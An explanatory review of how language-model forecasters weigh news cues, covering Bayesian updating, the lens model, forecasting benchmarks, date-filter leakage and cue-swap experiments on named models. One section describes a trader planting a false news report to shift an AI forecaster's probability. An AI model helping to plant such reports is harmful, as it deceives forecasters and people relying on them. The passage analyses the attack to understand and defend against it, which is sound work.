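# How language model forecasters weight irrelevant, redundant and misleading information

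## What makes a cue irrelevant, redundant or misleading

Forecasters built on language models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini estimate the probability of future events, such as a central bank cutting interest rates in March or a ceasefire holding until summer. Because a model's training stops at some date, the forecaster usually starts by searching for recent news, then has to reach a single probability from what it finds. Many of the articles are irrelevant to the question, several may be copies of one agency report, and a few may be wrong, either by mistake or deliberately.

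A cue is any piece of information that could affect the forecast, such as a news report, a stray number or the name of a newspaper. Its cue weight is how far the forecast moves when only that cue changes. This can differ a good deal from the weight the cue deserves, which probability theory gives exactly in simple cases.

### From question to probability

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system whose general design many later ones follow. The system receives a yes-or-no question with some background, the rules for settling it, and the relevant dates. One question asked whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before 1 May 2023.

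A language model first writes search queries based on the question and on sub-questions, so for an election the system looks up campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls. The system retrieves articles from news services, and a cheaper model rates the relevance of each one from its title and first 250 words. The system drops the low scorers, summarises the rest, and gives the forecasting model the best 15 summaries, most relevant first. The researchers instruct that model to restate the question, argue for and against, weigh the arguments, and check its first answer against base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. The system collects three forecasts from GPT-4 under different instructions and three from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained further on good forecasts. It combines the six in a trimmed mean, an average that discounts the most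 extreme values.

An article can earn a high relevance rating because it is about the question, yet give no reason to change the answer. Two copies of the same agency report will both score well, and the 2024 outline has no step for merging them. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), a test bed for forecasting systems, merges near-duplicate search results before any model reads them, so that repeated coverage is not counted as extra evidence.

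### How good the forecasts are

Researchers mostly grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. They average it over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the probability is 43% gets the best expected score by answering 43%. Because squared probabilities are hard to picture, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. It is one minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage, so perfect forecasts score 100% and constant answers of 50% score 50%.

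By late 2026 the best systems forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing contest to forecast events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Half its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and half from data series such as share prices. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, is recognisably based on the 2024 pipeline. It uses sub-questions, runs searches, filters information and has one model review the reasoning of several others. On market questions it scored 76.6 on the Brier Index on 11 August, against 75.6 for the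 superforecasters, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but the objection is fair, and the institute concedes that its statistical link between old and new questions weakens with time. However, a separate contest with fresh human forecasts gave similar results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. Conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") are probably still harder for AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on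 these.

ForecastBench gives its entrants the market price for each market question, which is a very good cue. Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries still scored significantly worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests.

### The arithmetic of a single report

Suppose a forecaster must estimate the probability that dockworkers at a port will strike before the end of the month, and one in five similar disputes has ended in a strike. The starting probability, called the prior, is then 20%, or odds of 1:4 in favor of a strike.

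Now a local newspaper reports that talks have broken down. Suppose newspapers carry such a report in 60% of the disputes that end in a strike and in 20% of the disputes that do not. The report is three times as probable if a strike is coming, and that number, 3, is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a very simple form in odds:

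new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here 1:4 times 3 gives odds of 3:4, or a probability of 3/7, about 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 disputes, 20 end in a strike, and the report appears in 12 of those. It also appears in 16 of the 80 that end without a strike. So 12 of the 28 disputes with the report end in a strike.

A missing report is also a cue. If the newspapers had reported nothing, the dispute would have been one of the other 72, of which only 8 end in a strike, and the right forecast would have dropped to 11%.

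Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A report with ratio 3 always adds about 1.1 to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), whatever the forecast was before. The change in percentage points, however, depends on the starting forecast. The same report would raise a forecast of 20% to 43% but one of 97% only to 99%, so an experimenter who measured the change in percentage points could wrongly conclude that the reader who started at 97% had almost ignored the report.

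### Irrelevant cues

An irrelevant cue has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose an article about new cranes appears during half of all port disputes, whether or not a strike follows. Among the 28 disputes with the report of failed talks, the article appears in 6 of the 12 that end in a strike and 8 of the 16 that do not. A strike therefore follows in 6 of the 14 disputes with both the report and the article, which is 43%, the same as the forecast without the article.

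Whether a cue is irrelevant in this sense depends on the question. The crane article might matter a great deal to a forecast of how many containers the port will handle next year. It may also look highly relevant to the strike, because its headline names the port and it quotes the union, even if such articles are no more common before strikes than before settlements.

### Redundant cues

A redundant cue would be informative alone but adds little or nothing once the other cues are known. Suppose a news site reprints the newspaper's story word for word, as it does with all the newspaper's stories. A cue's likelihood ratio depends on what the reader already knows, so the reprint has a ratio of 3 for somebody who has seen neither version but a ratio of 1 for somebody who has read the original. Once the original had appeared, the site was certain to reprint it whether or not there was going to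 be a strike, so the forecast should stay at 43%.

A forecaster that treats the reprint as new evidence multiplies the odds by 3 again, which raises them from 3:4 to 9:4 and the forecast from 43% to 69%.

The Brier score measures how much double counting hurts a forecast. If the true chance is 43%, a forecast of 43% has an expected score of 0.245. Counting the newspaper story twice raises the forecast to 69%, which has an expected score of 0.314. That is worse than answering 50%, and worse than the 0.297 of a forecaster who never saw the story and stayed at 20%. When two reports overlap only in part, such as articles by reporters who spoke to the same official, the second report deserves a likelihood ratio between 1 and 3.

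A cue can also be redundant because the prior already reflects it. Suppose the 20% was a market price from the day after the story came out, rather than a historical rate. The traders had already read the story, so a forecaster that starts from their price and multiplies by 3 counts the story twice, even though it saw the story only once. This could be one reason so many ForecastBench entries did worse than the price they were given. Dominus's figures can't confirm this, because a forecaster with any other kind of poor judgment would also do worse than the price.

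### Misleading cues, honest and planted

A cue is misleading if it moves a reader's forecast away from the true outcome. This can happen in two ways, which call for different responses.

Even when the newspaper correctly reports that talks have collapsed, the two sides may still settle at the last minute. In the example, 16 of the 28 disputes with the report end without a strike, so a reader who correctly moves from 20% to 43% moves away from the outcome in most of them. Using the report still improves accuracy on average, because the gains when a strike occurs outweigh the losses when it doesn't. Over all 28 disputes, the average Brier score is 0.245 for readers who use the report and 0.297 for readers who ignore it. A forecaster that learned from its misses to disregard such reports would become less accurate.

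A planted report is a false report published to move a forecast. Suppose a trader who has bet on a strike invents the story of the failed talks. The trader would publish it whether or not a strike was coming, so its likelihood ratio is near 1 and the forecast should return to about 20%, even though a genuine report with the same text would deserve a ratio of 3. The planted report may even be weak evidence against a strike, because a forger may prefer disputes where a strike is unlikely and the low price leaves the most room for profit.

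Readers seldom know whether a report is genuine or forged. Suppose a trader is at work in half of all disputes and plants the story wherever no genuine one has appeared. The story now appears in 80% of disputes that end in a strike and in 60% of the others, so its likelihood ratio falls to 4/3 and the correct forecast falls from 43% to 25%, barely above the prior. Forgery therefore makes genuine reports less informative too, because the lower forecast also applies to an honest newspaper's story unless the reader can tell where it came from.

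### How an experiment isolates one cue

Real articles do not have known likelihood ratios, so experimenters usually measure instead how far the forecast moves when they add, remove or alter one cue while keeping everything else the same. This is hard to do with a system that searches the web, because a second search may return different pages.

Tao and colleagues deal with this by storing the evidence. Every two days from 14 September 2026, they recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 market questions that were still open. After the questions had closed, they replayed the stored results to four language models. They treat a forecast as depending on the question, the evidence, the notes carried over from earlier dates and the model, and they vary one of these at a time. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, which was more than the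 spread between models. All the models were less accurate than the market. Where the gap was large, the researchers attributed nearly three times as much of it to public information the model never received as to misreading the evidence it had. Weighing cues badly therefore explains only part of the models' errors, at least when nobody is trying to deceive the system.

A language model can produce different forecasts from the same evidence because it chooses its words partly at random. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a forecaster built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, twice on the same questions, changing only the random seed. The two forecasts differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% flipped across the 50% line. With this amount of random variation, or noise floor, the forecast for the dock strike could go from 43% to 49% with no new evidence, and an experimenter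 who had just added the article about cranes might attribute the change to the article. Random movements up and down largely cancel when the experimenter averages signed changes, but they do not cancel in the average size of a change or in a count of flips. For those two measures, the experimenter has to subtract the noise floor before explaining what remains. Each new model needs its own measurement, since a stronger one may well be steadier.

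Besides changing the evidence, adding an article lengthens the input and can displace another article that the model would have read. Experimenters therefore repeat the test with a placebo article, a neutral or genuine text, in place of the test article and compare the results. For each question, Lu and Zhang used five balanced articles on the same topic as placebos. These raised the Qwen system's average forecast by 0.036, although balanced coverage should leave a forecast roughly unchanged. Without the comparison, experimenters would have attributed that rise to the test article.

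*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) also compares an article with a counter-article that uses facts from the same period to argue the opposite direction. If each article moves the forecast in the direction it argues, their content is causing the change. If both raise the forecast, the cause is more likely the extra text. The comparison articles had to pass the same quality checks as the test articles, which matters because a poorly written comparison article would make the test article's effect look larger than it is.

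### When the answer leaks into the test

Most of these experiments use questions that are already settled so that researchers can score the forecasts at once. However, the outcome can leak into the test, for example through the model's training. *One Fabrication Is Enough* checked for this by asking each model, without retrieval, about some 20 dated events of 2026 and four earlier events as controls. Every model answered the controls and returned "unknown" for every 2026 event.

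Retrieved pages are the harder problem. The usual precaution is to limit searches to pages from before a cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this on 393 settled questions with Google and 389 with DuckDuckGo, using the day each question opened as the cutoff. On Google, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and at least one revealed the answer for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

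The pages got through in several ways. A database of missile launches dated from 2017, but its owners had updated it through 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information itself, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. A page dated 2020 described Finland joining NATO in 2023. The subtlest case was a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025. It contained no war, which almost settles whether there would be one by 2024, and so the omission was informative, as was the lack of newspaper reports in the dock dispute.

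El Lahib and colleagues then gave the pages to the open model gpt-oss-120b and had it forecast 93 of the questions. Its Brier score was 0.108 with the strongly leaking pages, 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.244 with no pages, so dozens of leak-free pages barely helped it on these questions. The researchers had picked questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, so the gap between leaking and leak-free pages does not represent the average question. The same model also judged which pages leaked, though its labels agreed reasonably well with those of human readers.

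This makes older results look less certain. Halawi and colleagues found that news retrieval improved plain GPT-4's score from 0.206 to 0.186, but El Lahib and colleagues list Halawi's system among those that relied on date filters or publication dates. Some of the improvement may have come from leakage, and the published scores do not show how much. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2026) therefore urges caution about claims that models match or exceed human forecasters.

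Leakage also makes it harder to measure how much weight a model gives to other cues. Suppose a page that reveals the outcome of the dock strike question has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which takes the forecast from 43% to 99.9%. Adding another report with a ratio of 3 then moves the forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and an experimenter may conclude that the model ignores newspapers. A planted report would look just as harmless, because the page containing the result would outweigh it.

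Some studies have taken better precautions against leaked outcomes. Lu and Zhang dated each article by the day a crawler collected it rather than by the date printed on it. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page describes a test by the company FutureSearch in which systems research 1,907 settled questions inside a frozen copy of the internet. Tao and colleagues captured their search results while the questions were still open. When they repeated the searches after the questions had closed, with date filters on, the results all but stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

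## Recognising a cue and giving it weight

In the dock dispute, arithmetic gives the exact weight each cue deserves. With real questions, researchers have to estimate that weight from past cases and then work out how much weight the judge gave the cue. Psychologists have done this for people since the 1950s, using Egon Brunswik's lens model. Researchers now apply the same approach to language models, and have found that some models can identify which of two sources has the better track record but don't use that information when choosing between them.

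### The lens model

Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens between the outcome and the judge. Each cue has a validity, which is how well it predicts the outcome, and a weight, which is how much the judge relies on it. Judgments are accurate to the extent that the weights match the validities.

To estimate the weights, researchers collect many judgments and fit a regression, the formula that best predicts those judgments from the cues:

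J = b₀ + Σ bᵢCᵢ

J is the judgment, Cᵢ is the value of cue i, bᵢ is the weight the judge gives that cue, and Σ means the sum over all the cues. The constant b₀ is the judgment when every cue is zero. A second regression uses the same cues to predict the actual outcome, so its weights are the ones the judge should give the cues. A regression's residual is the part of the judgment or outcome that it fails to predict.

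Suppose J is a forecast of the dock strike in log-odds, and the newspaper report is coded as 1 if it appears and 0 if it doesn't. The odds of a strike are 3:4 if the report appears and 1:8 if it doesn't. The first odds are six times the second, so the right weight for the report is the natural logarithm of 6, about 1.8. The right weight for the article about cranes is 0. Because the reprint appears whenever the original does, regression can't separate the weights a judge gave to each. An experimenter would have to show the judge one without the other.

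The lens model equation, which Ledyard Tucker published in its standard form in 1964, splits accuracy into its sources:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction of them from the cues.
- Rₛ is consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the regression's prediction of them. It falls when the judge weights the same cue differently from one case to the next.
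- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions.
- C, without a subscript, is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. It is above zero if the judge picks up something valid that the linear formulas leave out.

G doesn't measure whether a forecaster moves far enough on each cue, because correlations ignore scale. A forecaster that moved only half as far as it should on every cue would still have a G of 1, but its probabilities would not be extreme enough and its Brier score would be worse. The regressions also describe the results of judgment rather than the steps that lead to it. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* tries to overcome this limitation with a model of the process itself.

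### How well people's weights match

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments in all. The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. Both found fairly high achievement on average.

In the 2007 figures, matching averaged 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. Their product is 0.51, close to the average achievement of 0.55. People therefore lost about as much accuracy by applying their weights inconsistently as by having the wrong weights. A formula that applied each person's own weights consistently would have reached 0.64. Averaging several runs of a language model, as Halawi's system does, should bring some of the same benefit.

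Matching was 0.88 with two or three cues but 0.71 with more than three. Overlap between cues also seemed to reduce matching, which averaged 0.89 when the cues were unrelated and 0.76 when they overlapped heavily. Tasks with many cues tend to have more overlap. Some of the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of cues, but it was not statistically significant under one of their two methods (p = 0.072).

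Most of the tasks also let people practise. In those that didn't, matching was only 0.70 and achievement 0.44. Telling people how the cues related to the outcome helped them learn, but telling them only whether each judgment had been right did not measurably help.

Some of these figures are probably too low. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, object that earlier reviews did not correct for flaws such as measurement error. In their own review of 31 studies, these corrections raised the components of the equation. Corrections cannot raise every low figure, however. In one of the studies, three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their judgments had almost exactly zero correlation with how long the patients lived. In another, managers and sales staff forecasting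 the advertising sales of *Time* magazine reached a correlation of 0.75.

### Swapping the track records of two sources

A regression needs many cases and works poorly when cues overlap. With a language model, it is easier to change one cue and ask again. Zhang, Jiang and Lu did this in October with 500 short fictional scenarios and 13 models (*What Counts as Evidence?*, 2026).

One scenario asks whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet at 14:00. One source supports the upper cabinet and another the lower. The text also gives each source's track record. One was right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then exchange the two records, leave everything else alone and ask again. If A and B are the two possible answers, they calculate:

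swap effect = share of B answers when B's source has the better record − share of B answers when A's source has it

In a separate request, the model is asked which source has the better record. Neither request includes the model's answer to the other.

The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The first column of figures is the percentage of correct answers about the better source. The other columns show how many percentage points the model's choices moved when one cue changed.

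| Model | Names the better source (%) | Track records swapped | Independent evidence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
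| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol are almost equally good at naming the better source, but the swap had no effect on one and moved the other by the full 100 points. The five models missing from the table are smaller and recognised the better source less often. Two of them mostly failed to answer in the required format.

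Random variation can't explain gaps this large. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B changed only about 0.4% of their answers when given identical requests again. Failure to recognise the cue doesn't explain the small shifts either. Qwen3.5-27B moved by the same 0.7 points in the scenarios where it had named the better source correctly both before and after the swap. GPT-5.4 could give the exact number of correct reports 95% of the time, but it moved by only 6 points.

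Naming the better source is an easy test, though. When both sources had the same record, Qwen3.5-27B never answered that they were equal and Qwen3.8-27B hardly ever did, while GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.3 did so in at least 99% of cases. The Qwen models' scores of 99% may therefore overstate how well they understand the records. Zhang and colleagues also ran the Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning switched off but left the commercial models on their providers' settings, so reasoning before answering may explain part of the gap.

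### What the right response to the swap would be

These items have no official correct answer because the scenario doesn't include the binder's location, but a reader can still work out a sensible response.

Suppose the two cabinets are equally likely at first. A report from a source that is right 7 times in 8 has a likelihood ratio of 7. A report from a source that is right half the time has a ratio of 1, so it is irrelevant, and the better source's answer has an 87.5% probability of being correct. Swapping the sources' records should move the probability of the lower cabinet from 12.5% to 87.5%, a change of 75 points. But the models had to choose a cabinet rather than give a probability, and the best choice is always the better source's answer. On these assumptions, the correct swap effect is 100 points.

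Eight reports is a short record, so a cautious reader might put the better source's accuracy at 80% instead. That reduces the change in probability to 60 percentage points, but the right choice stays the same.

The starting odds matter more, because each scenario also contains a trusted record of the state of things at 10:00, and a binder that was in the upper cabinet then may well still be there. A reader who began with odds of more than 7:1 on the upper cabinet should choose it both before and after the swap. The researchers had also removed part of the identifying label from the evidence in this test, so a report might be about another binder. If there is an even chance of that, and a report about another binder gives no information about the right one, the better source's likelihood ratio falls from 7 to 2.2. A reader who began with a probability of 69% for the upper cabinet would then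 be justified in never switching.

A swap effect of zero is therefore not necessarily a mistake, though this defence looks weak for Qwen3.8-27B. In another part of the study, the model's choices moved by 44 points when a report described events after the trusted record rather than before it, which wouldn't have happened if the model always assumed the old record still held.

Forced choices also hide changes in a model's probabilities. If the swap lowered a model's probability from 95% to 60%, its choice would stay the same and the measured effect would be zero, even though the model had given the track records considerable weight. An experimenter would need to ask for probabilities to learn how a forecaster weights its sources.

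### Independence, time and order

Text order is an irrelevant cue and should have no effect, because every report states when its event happened. GPT-6 Sol, Kimi-K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 come close to ignoring it. Qwen3.5-27B leaned strongly towards whatever came last (−43.7 points), whereas the smaller InternVL3.5-14B leaned towards what came first (+39.4 points).

Event time deserves a large weight. If a trusted record exists from 10:00, a report about 08:00 is out of date, but a report about 12:00 may contain news. GPT-6 Sol almost always changed its choice in response to event time. Claude Opus 4.7 moved by only 25 points, although it was among the models least affected by text order.

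The figures for independence are harder to judge. This test compares reports that go back to separate original records with reports that share one. Two independent reports from sources that are right 7 times in 8 have a combined likelihood ratio of 49, against 7 for a single report. From even odds, the second report raises the probability from 88% to 98%, which makes no difference to a forced choice. If the sources are right only half the time, neither one report nor two provides any evidence. So GPT-6 Sol's 0.7 may be sensible, and GPT-5.4's 70.2 isn't clearly a strength.

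The weight a model gives to independence also varies between scenarios. In a separate comparison, two speakers agreed, and the researchers varied only whether both speakers relied on the same original record. GPT-6 Sol moved by 42.3 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 58.7, far more than in the main test. Rewriting the scenarios in more natural language also changed some results. Claude Opus 4.7's independence effect fell from 55 points to 32.

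An ordinary accuracy test would have missed nearly all of this, because the eleven models that could reliably follow the format all scored above 96% when the researchers added a trusted record that settled the question.

### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues next tried to change the weights of three Qwen models without adding any evidence. They ran all 500 scenarios in five versions:

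- the original text;
- the original with extra text of similar length and no useful content, which does the job of a placebo article;
- the original with the relevant facts about each source restated in a paragraph;
- the same facts set out as a ledger, arranged by source;
- the ledger followed by a general rule for weighing evidence.

The rule instructs the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. The model should not decide based on text order alone. The rule doesn't specify which answer to choose.

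For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts raised the swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points. The effect was 25.2 points with the ledger and 64.4 with the rule. For Qwen3.6-27B, it rose from 4.6 points to 13.6 with the restated facts, 17.8 with the ledger and 65.0 with the rule. The placebo text did not raise the swap effect in either model, so the longer input does not explain why the models gave the track records more weight.

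By contrast, most of the reduction in Qwen3.5-27B's text-order effect didn't depend on the facts. The placebo alone cut the effect from 41.8 points to 16.0, and restating the facts cut it further to 6.6.

The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly reacted to the track records in any version, but the rule made it more sensitive to whether two speakers had separate evidence (from 36 points to 58). All four additions made its text order effect worse. Qwen3.5-27B didn't improve in every way either, as its response to event time was about 12 points lower with the rule added than with the ledger alone.

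This experiment didn't include Qwen3.8-27B, the model with a swap effect of zero. In an earlier trial, the researchers added the exact counts of correct reports to its input, and its swap effect stayed at zero. The same addition raised the swap effects of the other two 27B models to more than 20 points.

These results show that the weight a model gives a cue can depend heavily on its instructions. They are weaker evidence that instructions improve judgment, because the rule names the same cues the researchers measured, so a model that just followed it would score well. The rule also doesn't specify how far to move a forecast, so a model could follow it and still move much too far.

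### Weights in court and credit decisions

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, fitted lens model regressions to language models and organisations. They used an organisation's past decisions in place of the lens model's usual outcome, so a close match means that the language model decides for the same reasons as the organisation, even if those reasons are bad. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they point in opposite directions.

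The first test used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, with 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delay and access to counsel. The similarity between the models' weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the cues, which could have helped it, though Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost the same. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also predicted its decisions better (r = 0.85).

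Describing the court's weights in words, with cues marked as strong, moderate or weak indicators, raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68. Much the same help worked best for people in the studies Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed.

Giving the models the lender's weights hardly helped in the second test, on German consumer credit. Five models began with similarities between −0.25 and 0.06, and none got above 0.21 after reading the weights. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the models weren't guessing, because a regression on the cues could predict each model's decisions with an area under the curve above 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In lens model terms, their decisions were consistent but badly matched to the lender's weights.

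Models with similar accuracy also rated very different shares of applicants as good risks. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% as good risks and was 52.5% accurate, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good risks and was 48.3% accurate. When the researchers told Grok 4.1 Fast how its decisions differed from the lender's, the share it rated as good risks rose from 37.5% to 99.5%.

Some of the mismatch may be welcome. The lender gave weight to sex and foreign-worker status in its past decisions, and the models relied on both less. A low similarity score is therefore a failure only if the target weights are worth copying.

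### Information that does not reach the answer

Researchers can only infer what a human judge noticed from what the person says or does, but with an open model they can also examine its internal states. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, splits the judge's side of the lens into two steps. The model first encodes the cues in its internal states and then reads those states out into an answer, and a cue can get lost at either step.

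Laubrock used probes, simple classifiers trained to recover a fact from a model's internal states, to measure how well six open models encode whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made the answers worse on average.

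Post-training had the opposite effect on statements containing a negation. The probes identified whether a statement was true almost perfectly in every model, but several models did not use this information in their answers until they were post-trained.

If a prompt says that 80% of the texts come from an AI instead of 50%, a model's log-odds that a given text is AI-written should rise by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. When the stated percentage changed, the raw models adjusted their log-odds too little, and most of the post-trained models adjusted them too much. A forecaster that behaved like those post-trained models would put too much weight on a base rate given in its instructions, but a test about authorship doesn't show that forecasters do this.

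Laubrock also trained a model on 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages. Even when every training example is correct, the weight a model learns for a cue can be wrong in a setting where the cue's validity is different.

These findings make Zhang and colleagues' results more believable, but they concern a failure at an earlier step. Laubrock's models held information they couldn't report when asked. GPT-5.4 and the Qwen models could report which source was better, and their answers stopped reflecting this only when they had to choose between the claims. A probe also shows only that information is available inside a model, not that the model uses it.

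Laubrock's pilot tests give another reason to ask for probabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 identified at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI-written, but its confidence ratings still distinguished them from human messages better than chance.

### Price, quality and context

A cue can also change how much weight other cues get. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this in September with 12 models and 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Their theory of human choice gives each product the value

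u = α_Q·q − α_P·p

where q is quality, p is price, and α_Q and α_P are the weights on them. A context that suggests pleasure should make a person care more about quality and less about price. A context that suggests routine shopping should do the reverse. The researchers varied five kinds of context, such as whether the buyer was treating themselves or making an ordinary purchase, and whether they were paying with a gift card or from a checking account.

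The models' choices superficially resembled people's. All 12 models chose the premium product more often in the pleasure contexts than in the practical ones, on average more than twice as often.

For the ten models that allowed it, the researchers then changed prices and qualities in small steps to see whether the weights had also shifted. Both weights shifted in the direction the theory predicts for people in only 26% of the combinations of model and context. Both shifted the wrong way in 12%, and only one shifted as predicted in the rest. All the models preferred lower prices and higher quality throughout, so they weren't choosing at random. The context seems to have pushed them towards the premium product without consistently changing how they traded price against quality.

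Larger models were not reliably less affected by context. Context affected the largest Gemma 3 model about three times as strongly as the smallest, but it affected the two larger Qwen 3 models less than the two smaller ones. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering didn't reduce the effect, and increased it in two of the four.

The comparison with people is indirect, because Sun and colleagues took the human pattern from a theory and earlier consumer studies and did not put the same questions to people. Some of the disagreement could come from the wording of the contexts.

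### Compared with people

On this evidence, models weight cues differently from people and from one another. The average person in the lens model studies had roughly the right weights but applied them inconsistently. The models in the credit study applied their weights very consistently, but those weights had little relation to the lender's. The two sets of results use different scales, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. People also did worse with more than three cues, and the credit files had 20.

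The differences between models are better established, because Zhang and colleagues gave them all the same questions. One model giving great weight to a newspaper's track record is little evidence that another will, even one from the same developer. GPT-5.4 moved by 6 points in the swap and GPT-6 Sol by 100. The three 27B Qwen models hardly moved, and the one with the highest version number moved least.

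The study had no human group, so we don't know how far people's answers would shift in the swap test. Asking people wouldn't tell us, because they are poor judges of how much weight they give each cue. To compare them with the models, a study would have to give people the same test and have both groups answer in probabilities.

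## Irrelevant text and irrelevant numbers

An irrelevant cue should not change a forecast. People often move their forecasts towards 50% when they receive one, and since the 1970s psychologists have studied when this happens. Irrelevant text also changes language models' forecasts, but in both directions and on different questions for different models, so the changes can be missed in average accuracy.

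### Dilution in people

In 1981 Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley found that people rely less on useful evidence when useless details accompany it, which psychologists call the dilution effect. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues review the research that followed. Much of it used written descriptions, where it is hard to be sure that a detail is useless. Participants may also reasonably assume that a researcher mentions a detail for a reason.

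Urn tasks avoid the first problem. The experimenter tells people how many balls of each colour are in each of two urns, draws from one of them, and asks which urn it is. If both urns contain the same share of white balls, a white ball has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Troutman and Shanteau found in 1977 that neutral samples like this still moved people's probabilities towards 50%. LaBella and Koehler tried to repeat the result in 2004 with people who revised their judgments one step at a time, but these people largely ignored the neutral evidence.

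In both studies the experimenters chose the sequence of draws in advance. Albertazzi and colleagues generated theirs at random and compared three versions of the same problem. In the first, participants read about thefts in a small town with two suspects. Some clues named a suspect, and others described the investigation without pointing to either. The second version kept the story but replaced each useless clue with a message that there was no new information. The third used urns and white balls. Participants knew how probable each kind of clue was under either answer, and earned more for accurate probability estimates.

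| What participants received | Changed their probability (%) | Average change (points) | Fit a "reset to 50%" rule (%) | Fit a "no change" rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless clue in a story | 76.3 | 14.2 | 36.7 | 46.9 |
| White ball | 63.6 | 10.3 | 21.6 | 65.5 |
| "No new information" in a story | 61.7 | 5.1 | 8.9 | 83.0 |

People changed their answer after 62% of the messages that openly contained no information, so much of the movement is noise. Subtracting the 5.1 points of movement after these messages, as a baseline for noise, leaves about 9 points for the useless clues. Many of the changes after useless clues were to exactly 50%, even when the earlier clues strongly favoured one suspect.

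In simulations based on these results, resets made beliefs less accurate and made people need much more evidence to decide. Albertazzi and colleagues point out that someone who wants to delay a decision could exploit this by publishing useless details, which would pass a fact-check because they are true.

### Averaging instead of adding

One explanation for dilution is that people average pieces of evidence when they should add them. Suppose a forecaster starts from even odds and receives evidence that supports 80%, which is odds of 4:1 or log-odds of 1.39. A neutral item supports 50%, or log-odds of 0. Bayes' rule adds the two, so the forecast stays at 80%. A forecaster who averages them gets 0.69, which is odds of 2:1 or 67%. With three neutral items, the average falls to 0.35 and the forecast to 59%.

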